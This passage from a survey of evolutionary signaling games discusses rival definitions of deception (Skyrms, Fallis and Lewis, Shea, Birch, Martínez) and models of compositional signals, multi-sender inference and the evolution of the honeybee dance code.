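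They also find a case of real deception in his original game. The sender uses signal 1 in state 1 and signal 2 in state 2 seven-ninths of the time, swaps those two signals otherwise, and always uses signal 3 in state 3. When the sender uses signal 1 in state 2, the signal lowers the probability of state 2, the true state, from 1/3 to 2/9. The receiver still does best with act 3 after either of the first two signals, so this too is an equilibrium.

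But in each state, the receiver does the same act in this equilibrium as in Skyrms's, and each player earns the same payoff in both. Fallis and Lewis count one equilibrium as deceptive and the other as informative but short of the whole truth because of a difference in probabilities that affects nobody's behavior or payoff. That is an uncomfortable result if deception is supposed to explain how signals evolve.

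Fallis and Lewis's other criticism is of how Skyrms measures the sender's benefit, which is meant to show that the misleading signal is no accident. He compares the sender's payoff with what it would be if the receiver knew the truth. In one of their examples, a misleading signal gives the sender 4 instead of 0, but another signal available in the same state gives 12. The misleading signal's payoff is below the state's average of 4.5, so evolution would make it rarer. Fallis and Lewis also drop the requirement that the receiver lose out, because people tell white lies for the listener's own good.

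Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of *Photinus* females, attract *Photinus* males and eat them. At equilibrium, the flash makes both kinds of female more probable without changing their ratio. Because the flash improves the male's accuracy, it is not deceptive by Fallis and Lewis's test, an awkward consequence that they accept.

### Functional content and a game of real deception

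Shea and colleagues agree that Skyrms's three-state game does not involve deception. They call it strategic withholding of information, because signal 1 correctly indicates that the state is 1 or 2, and the receiver's response does reasonably well in both. For them, deception requires a signal with false content, and they define a second kind of content that can be false.

Functional content depends on which states keep a signal in use. It exists only at an equilibrium maintained by some process of selection, and only if the receiver does not respond to all signals alike. Each player's baseline is their average payoff when the receiver picks the best response without using signals. The signal's functional content consists of the states in which the sender uses it and both players earn more than their baselines. If there are several such states, each counts in proportion to its probability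 given the signal and to the smaller of the two players' gains.

In Skyrms's game, the receiver's best act without signals is act 2, which gives the sender an average of 4 and the receiver 6.67. After signal 1, the sender gets 10 and the receiver 8 in both state 1 and state 2. The functional content is therefore "state 1 or state 2", which is true whenever the sender uses the signal.

Their example of real deception is a mating game in which a quarter of the males are of high quality. A display costs these males 1/4 and low-quality males 1/2. Before that cost, the payoffs to the male and the female are:

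| Male | Female mates | Female refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High quality | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Low quality | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

At the equilibrium, high-quality males always display, low-quality males display a third of the time, and females accept half of the males that display and none of the others. Half of the displays then come from low-quality males, so a female's average payoff is 1 whether she accepts or refuses a displaying male. A low-quality male who displays averages 1.5 minus 1/2 for the display, which equals the 1 he gets without displaying. A high-quality male averages 1.25 with the display and 1 without it. No individual can therefore gain by being the only one to change strategy.

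The display doesn't rule out either kind of male, so it expresses no proposition on Skyrms's account. But its functional content is "high quality", because both sides earn more than their baseline of 1 only with high-quality males. A low-quality male's display is therefore false. He has deceived the female if she accepts him, and has only tried to if she refuses. Fallis and Lewis count this as deception too, since his display lowers the probability that he is low quality from 3/4 to 1/2.

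Functional content also has problems. In some games with costly signals, both players do worse at an equilibrium than they would without signals, so the signals have no functional content even though they distinguish the states. Signals can also have false functional content when nobody is deceiving anyone. Shea and colleagues describe a common-interest game with three states but only two signals, in which one signal covers states 1 and 2. The response to that signal yields a payoff of 7 in state 1 but only 4, exactly the baseline, in state 2. The signal's functional content is therefore "state 1", which is false whenever the sender uses it in state 2. False content alone is thus a poor sign of deception, and a definition of deception must also require that the sender gains and the receiver loses.

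### Taking content from a different situation

Birch keeps Skyrms's informational definition but applies it to a different equilibrium. On his account, a signal's propositional content is the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, where each state has its own signal. In his example, a sender is needy or healthy, and a donor decides whether to give it water. At one equilibrium, needy senders always signal and healthy ones sometimes do. At the nearest separating equilibrium, usually only needy senders would signal. The signal therefore means "needy", so a healthy sender's signal is false.

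The account depends on how one divides the world into states. A vervet that gives the leopard call for a cheetah makes a mistake if leopards and cheetahs are separate states, but not if both belong to a single state, "large cat". Birch has no solution to this problem, and notes that it affects every theory of content based on information.

Skyrms later accepted that a signal's content can differ from the information it carries. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, take a signal's content from how senders use it when they and the receivers have common interests. The *Photinus* flash means that a *Photinus* female is ready to mate, because that is how members of the species use it with each other. The predator's flash is therefore false, whatever information it carries. Likewise, "wolf" would still mean wolf if most cries of "wolf" were false.

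This proposal and Birch's differ when players are far from a signaling system. Suppose the sender uses both signals 2 and 3 for state 3, choosing signal 2 in 49% of cases, and the receiver slightly favors act 1 over act 2 on hearing signal 1. In the nearest separating equilibrium, the sender would use signal 2 for state 2, so on Birch's account it means state 2, even though the sender never uses it in that state. Skyrms and Barrett say that it means state 3, which fits the players' behavior better. However, their proposal does not cover signals that players never use with a common interest.

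They also show how lying could develop from honest signaling. Wild capuchin monkeys sometimes give false predator alarms that scare dominant animals away from food. In the model, two urn learners first acquire a code for "predator" and "no predator". The sender then gains an extra urn that lets it give the predator signal when there is a chance to steal and no predator. Such chances arise in a quarter of rounds. In simulations of a million further rounds, the sender typically learned to lie in just those cases, and its lies succeeded about 90% of the time. The code usually survived, but it eventually broke down when chances to lie were much more frequent. This gives some support to Kant's claim, because the lies work only while honest use is common enough.

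### Deception or compromise?

Martínez (2019), in *Deception as Cooperation*, questions whether we should judge signals one at a time. He treats the sender's and receiver's strategies as parts of one channel that turns states into acts, and asks how well the channel serves each player. In Skyrms's three-state game, the equilibrium with the shared signal is best for the sender, who averages 10 while the receiver averages 8.67. In another equilibrium, with one signal for state 1 and another for states 2 and 3, the receiver averages 10 and the sender 4.67.

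Both equilibria convey 0.918 bits, so the receiver's problem in the first comes from which states the sender groups together, not from how much information the signals carry. Martínez argues that if the sender manipulates the receiver in the first, the receiver likewise manipulates the sender in the second by withholding act 3.

He also describes a compromise halfway between them, with average payoffs of 7.33 and 9.33. The sender can achieve it by sending a signal for act 3 70% of the time in state 1 and 30% of the time in state 2. In state 2, this signal lowers the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 0.3 and earns the sender 10 instead of 2, so it is deceptive by Skyrms's definition. A fair arrangement can therefore include "deceptive" signals. But the compromise is not an equilibrium, because the sender would gain by always sending that signal in states 1 and 2, so the players would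 need some way to enforce it.

In the forum post *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, Zack Davis grants that senders and receivers share a code that benefits both, but he wants to distinguish signals that help others decide from signals that control their decisions. His example is a health agency that advises the public against masks in order to save them for doctors. One reader replied that the agency would lose credibility for its next announcement, an effect that a single-round game leaves out. Another argued that deceivers exploit a code that most senders use in ways that help their listeners. This argument is close to Skyrms and Barrett's view, and it explains how one use of a signal can be deceptive even though the code as a whole benefits both sides.

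### Success without a shared code

All these accounts assume that players who coordinate perfectly are at least using signals in the same way. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues tested this with artificial agents that took turns as sender and receiver in a game with two states and two acts. The sender could not see what the receiver did, and neither agent knew in advance which act was right in which state. After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents earned the maximum reward, but the receiver responded to the signal as the sender would have in only 49% of cases.

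In about 40% of the 1,000 runs, the agents always interpreted the signals alike, and in another 40% they never did. In the second group, agent A used one code when speaking to B, and B used the opposite code when speaking to A. Communication still always succeeded, because each had learned to respond correctly to the other. By Skyrms's measure, a signal in these runs carries 1 bit of information to someone who knows which agent sent it, but none to someone who doesn't, if both agents speak equally often.

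When a third agent joined, average reward recovered only to 0.80 out of 1, with most of the shortfall in runs where the original pair had used opposite codes. An agent that responds to a signal the same way whoever sent it can succeed with both partners only if they use the same code. Groups that began with three agents who all interacted almost always developed a shared code, but when two of the three could not interact at first, opposite codes again appeared in about half of the cases.

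## From several senders to inference and compositional signals

Many natural signals involve more than two individuals. An alarm call can reach a whole group, and a bacterium responds to the combined chemical output of its neighbors. Skyrms therefore extended Lewis's game to small networks. In one, two senders each observe part of the state of the world, and the receiver has to combine the information from both.

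There are four states. Sender A sees only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and sends red or green. Sender B sees only whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}, and sends blue or yellow. The receiver sees both signals and chooses one of four acts. All three players get a payoff of 1 if the act fits the state and 0 otherwise. If A uses red for {1, 2} and B uses blue for {1, 3}, red and blue together leave only state 1 possible. If the states are equally likely, each signal carries 1 bit of information about the state, and the two together carry 2.

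As in the two-player game, signaling systems are strict equilibria, because a player who deviates alone causes a wrong act. They are the only strict equilibria. A strict equilibrium must use all four pairs of signals, because the receiver could change its response to an unused pair without losing anything. Four states can produce four pairs only if each state produces a different one, and the receiver's best response is then the right act in every state. But the game also has partial pooling equilibria, so a signaling system can evolve but isn't certain to.

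### Inference without logical concepts

Combining signals can amount to drawing a conclusion. In the 2008 draft of *Signals*, Skyrms imagines a monkey that learns from one sender that a snake or a leopard is near, and from another that there is no snake. The monkey would do well to respond as if a leopard were near.

The conclusion that matters depends on the acts available. Suppose A sees whether p is true, B sees whether q is true, and the receiver has only two acts. Act 1 is right if exactly one of p and q is true (exclusive or), and act 2 is right otherwise.

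| p | q | Signals | Right act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | Red, blue | Act 2 |
| True | False | Red, yellow | Act 1 |
| False | True | Green, blue | Act 1 |
| False | False | Green, yellow | Act 2 |

If the four cases are equally likely, neither signal alone helps the receiver. After red, for example, each act is right half the time. A receiver that always succeeds must therefore be computing exclusive or. To do this it needs only four habits, one for each pair of signals, and rewards can build these up one at a time. This is a kind of proto-logic, since the receiver acts on the right conclusion without a concept of p, q or "or".

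### Voting, teamwork, chains and dialogues

Several senders can also help when they all observe the same thing but make mistakes. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and each of three senders has an independent 10% chance of misperceiving the state. The receiver can count signals but can't tell who sent them. If it follows the majority, it errs only when at least two senders do, so its error rate is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single sender. In Skyrms's simulations this arrangement almost always evolved, although the senders' code and the receiver's voting rule had to evolve together.

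In the teamwork problem, one sender signals to two receivers. The sender sees which of four states holds and sends one of two signals to each receiver. Each receiver chooses between two acts, and everyone gets a payoff of 1 only if the combination of acts fits the state. The signaling systems are again the only strict equilibria.

In a chain, a sender signals to an intermediary, who signals to a receiver. Signaling evolves very slowly in chains, perhaps because the players must solve several coordination problems at once. It evolves much faster if the sender and receiver already have codes, even different ones, because only the intermediary has to learn. An intermediary who translates correctly always succeeds, one who always sends the same signal succeeds half the time, and one who reverses the translation never succeeds. Selection therefore favors correct translation from the start.

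A dialogue works similarly. One player faces one of two decision problems, which depend on different facts, and signals which problem it has. The other player chooses which fact to observe and signals the answer. This exchange also evolves slowly if the players start with no signals. If they already have signals for the answers, only the question has to evolve, and that is no harder than the original two-state game.

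Barrett and Skyrms's *Self-Assembling Games* (2015) uses the term "modular composition" for this way of building complex games from simpler ones. Travis LaCroix applied the idea to logical operations in *Using Logic to Evolve More Logic* (2019) and found that complex operations can evolve more efficiently from simpler ones than from scratch.

### Learning how to divide the states

In a compositional language, the meaning of a complex expression follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Human languages have this property, and some animal signals may too. In *On the Evolution of Compositional Language*, Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms (2020) mention the alarm calls of suricates, which combine information about the kind of predator and the urgency of the threat.

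Jeffrey Barrett had adapted the two-sender game in 2007 to study how such signals might begin. Both senders see the full state, but each has only two signals, so they must learn which distinctions to draw. There are three ways to split four states into two pairs. Any two different splits together identify the state, because a pair from one and a pair from the other share exactly one state. If both senders learn the same split, the receiver can succeed only half the time.

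Suppose the states are a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit and a blue suit. One sender may come to signal the garment and the other the color, but a sender could just as well learn to separate "red dress or blue suit" from "blue dress or red suit". The categories are therefore as conventional as the signals. In simulations over a million rounds, urn learners always did better than chance, and their overall success rate was above 0.80 in about 73% of runs.

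### The case of the missing "red"

Michael Franke, Shane Steinert-Threlkeld and LaCroix objected that the receiver in this game does not understand the parts of a signal. It has a separate urn for each pair, so what it learns about "red dress" doesn't affect its response to "blue dress", and the four pairs might as well be four unrelated words. Barrett and colleagues concede that each pair looks like a single signal in a simpler game.

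LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, made the objection precise with a test. After the players have reached a signaling system, one sender replaces a signal with a new one and uses the new signal in exactly the same states. Freeborn illustrates this with two senders who describe a professor's clothes. Sender A says "dress" or "suit", and sender B says "red" or "blue". Then B forgets "red" and says "rouge" instead.

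A receiver who knows no French should still gather from "dress" and "rouge" that the professor is wearing a dress. But the receiver in Barrett's game has no experience with this pair. Its urn for the pair starts with one ball for each act, so it guesses among all four. The table gives the information that each pair carries about the receiver's act, in bits:

| Signals | Receiver with one urn per pair | Compositional receiver |
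| --- | --- | --- |
| Dress, blue | 2 | 2 |
| Suit, blue | 2 | 2 |
| Dress, rouge | 0 | 1 |
| Suit, rouge | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 |

Before the change, every pair carried 2 bits. The receiver with one urn per pair therefore loses 1 bit on average, while a compositional receiver would lose half a bit. The replacement initially cuts the success rate from 100% to 62.5% for the first receiver and to 75% for the compositional one.

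The senders lose nothing, because "rouge" divides the states just as "red" did. LaCroix concludes that the signals are compositional for the senders but not for the receiver. He argues that the game needs a different structure and that a different learning rule would not help, since the test concerns how the players behave once they have a signaling system, however they reached it.

### Giving the parts a meaning of their own

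Franke had already proposed a different learning rule, called spill-over learning. After a success, the learner also strengthens similar choices, in proportion to their similarity, and weakens competing ones. A complex signal AB counts as similar to both A and B. A sender who meets a new combination of familiar features is therefore more likely to combine the familiar signals for them. Ordinary urn learning lacks this creativity, but spill-over learning requires the modeler to supply the measure of similarity, and Freeborn objects that this measure accounts for much of the result.

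LaCroix and Freeborn disagree about whether spill-over learners pass the replacement test. LaCroix argues that they still lose the information in any complex signal that has a new part, while Freeborn argues that they keep what the familiar part conveys. The answer seems to depend on whether earlier successes with "red dress" count toward "rouge dress" when learners first encounter it.

Barrett and colleagues instead changed the game so that single signals would be useful. The state is a black dog, a white dog, a black cat or a white cat, and in each round the receiver must identify the color, the animal or both. Two more players, called executives, learn to manage the others. The executive sender sees what the task requires and decides whether A, B or both will signal. The executive receiver sees who has signaled and decides whether to treat the basic receiver's choice as a color, an animal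 or both.

Each signal also reduces the players' reward. Suppose a success earns 1.5 when the task requires one property and 2 when it requires both, and each signal subtracts 0.5. In a one-property task, the players then net 1 with one signal but only 0.5 with two. They learn to send just the signal they need, which works only if that signal means something by itself. Barrett and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 million rounds each. In 97.5% of them, the players became almost perfectly efficient, choosing the right act with as few signals as possible. This figure fell to 61% when each signal subtracted 0.3, and to 26% when it subtracted 0.1, because the second signal then hardly reduced the reward.

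Payoff penalties for sending or attending to signals do not always help signaling evolve. In one of Skyrms's two-state examples, the states have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, sending one of the signals reduces the sender's payoff by 0.3, and attending to signals reduces the receiver's payoff by 0.1. A population can then get stuck in a strict equilibrium where senders always send the signal with no penalty and receivers always choose the act that suits the more probable state.

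Some of the less efficient languages in the executive model go beyond simple conjunction. In one, sender B's signals stood for black and white, while sender A's separated "white dog or black cat" from "black dog or white cat". A's signals were useless alone, but combined with B's color signal they identified the animal. Barrett and colleagues compare A's signals to the word "only", which is rarely useful alone but has a precise effect in "only child".

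LaCroix credits the model's success to the executives, since the basic players still play the old two-sender game. The basic receiver also still has one urn for each pair of signals. It can respond to a familiar signal sent alone, but it might not respond correctly to the same signal paired with an unfamiliar one.

Steinert-Threlkeld sought a richer kind of composition in *Towards the Emergence of Non-trivial Compositionality* (2020). He calls a language trivially compositional if all its complex expressions work by overlap, as "red dress" applies to whatever is both red and a dress. "Smallest dress" works differently, because whether a dress is the smallest depends on the other dresses present. He proved that several common assumptions guarantee trivial composition. LaCroix lists them: the players communicate about a fixed set of states, success means identifying the true state, and messages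 have a fixed length and draw on fixed sets of signals.

Steinert-Threlkeld therefore let the objects under discussion change from round to round and used neural networks as players. As Freeborn describes the result, some signals came to indicate a dimension, such as size, and others came to indicate whether the sender meant the object highest or lowest on that dimension. This resembles the distinction between content words, such as nouns, and function words, such as determiners. However, this result requires much more complex learners than urns.

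### A receiver that learns from each part

Freeborn kept Barrett's game but changed what the receiver learns from. His "minimalist" receiver has one urn for each part of a signal: "dress", "suit", "red" and "blue". When an act succeeds after the signal "red dress", the receiver adds a ball for that act to both the "red" urn and the "dress" urn.

If this receiver drew from the two urns in the usual way, it would be right only half the time, even with perfect senders. In the long run, the "dress" urn contains equal numbers of balls for the red dress and the blue dress, and the "red" urn contains equal numbers for the red dress and the red suit. Of all the balls in the two urns, half are for the red dress, a quarter are for the blue dress, and a quarter are for the red suit.

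But the right act does have the most balls, so Freeborn makes the receiver choose it more often by using a rule called softmax. An act with n balls then has a probability proportional to exp(n/T), and a lower T favors the leading act more strongly. Suppose the red dress has 10T balls, the blue dress and the red suit have 5T each, and the blue suit has none. The receiver then picks the red dress 98.7% of the time. When "rouge" replaces "red", the "dress" urn still makes the two dresses equally likely, and more likely than the suits. The receiver therefore keeps about 1 bit in those rounds and loses about half a bit on average, as a compositional receiver should.

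Freeborn answers the possible objection that softmax is just a convenient addition. He argues that choosing in proportion to past rewards is also an arbitrary rule. He also proposes a "generalist" receiver, which learns from both the parts and the whole pair. It chooses by the whole pair, so it needs no sharpening, and it reaches signaling systems as often as the ordinary receiver. But it passes the replacement test only if it assumes that a new signal is independent of the familiar one beside it. If all acts are initially equally likely after any pair containing "rouge", the generalist also loses almost a full bit.

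Freeborn suggests that his receivers could learn other logical operations, such as exclusive or. The generalist can, because it has a separate response for each pair, but the minimalist can't, because it only adds up how strongly each part favors an act. In the earlier table, let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which red, green, blue and yellow favor act 1 over act 2. Exclusive or requires a + d and b + c to be positive, and a + c and b + d to be negative. This is impossible because each pair of sums adds up to a + b + c + d, which can't be both positive and negative. So a receiver that learns only from separate parts can handle a new word, but it can't learn a task in which the parts matter only in combination.

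People learn compositional signals much more easily than the learners in these models do, so the puzzle is why those learners struggle. Freeborn cites experiments in which participants quickly developed signals with reusable parts and understood new combinations of them.

### Changing an established code

Replacing a whole code is riskier than replacing a word, because senders and receivers have to change together. Chrupała (2026), in *The rise and evolution of a referential code*, simulated such a change in colonies of bee-like agents. Honeybees dance to show others where food is. On horizontal combs they point straight at it, while on vertical combs they use a gravity code, in which the dance's angle from the vertical gives the food's direction relative to the sun. In the model, colonies that foraged better left more offspring. Pointing evolved when food was moderately hard to find, but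 not when it was very scarce or very plentiful. Chrupała then rewarded vertical combs and tried two ways for receivers to read a dance on a tilted comb. With the best settings for each, the gravity code replaced pointing in 95 of 100 new runs for one and 90 of 100 for the other, and foraging never collapsed. Those settings combined a large reward with fast mutation, which Chrupała does not consider especially realistic, so the result shows only that such a transition is possible.

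### The distance to human language

An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine responds to the objection that human language is more complex and subtle than these signals. It argues that language just needs a more sophisticated evolutionary model, but also that such explanations are more compelling when they start from limited, generic resources. The compositional models make it harder to combine sophistication with limited resources, since they add executives, measures of similarity or neural networks.

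In his review of *Signals*, *A Glass Half-Full* (2012), Kim Sterelny admires how much the book gets from a very simple model but, as its title suggests, thinks the model goes only part of the way. Sterelny (2017) later examined how far this kind of modeling applies to the transition from communication like that of great apes to something closer to language. He defends a gradual route to ostensive communication, in which speakers make it plain that they intend to convey something. A receiver in Lewis's game only has to respond correctly to a signal, but a human listener often has to work out what the speaker meant.
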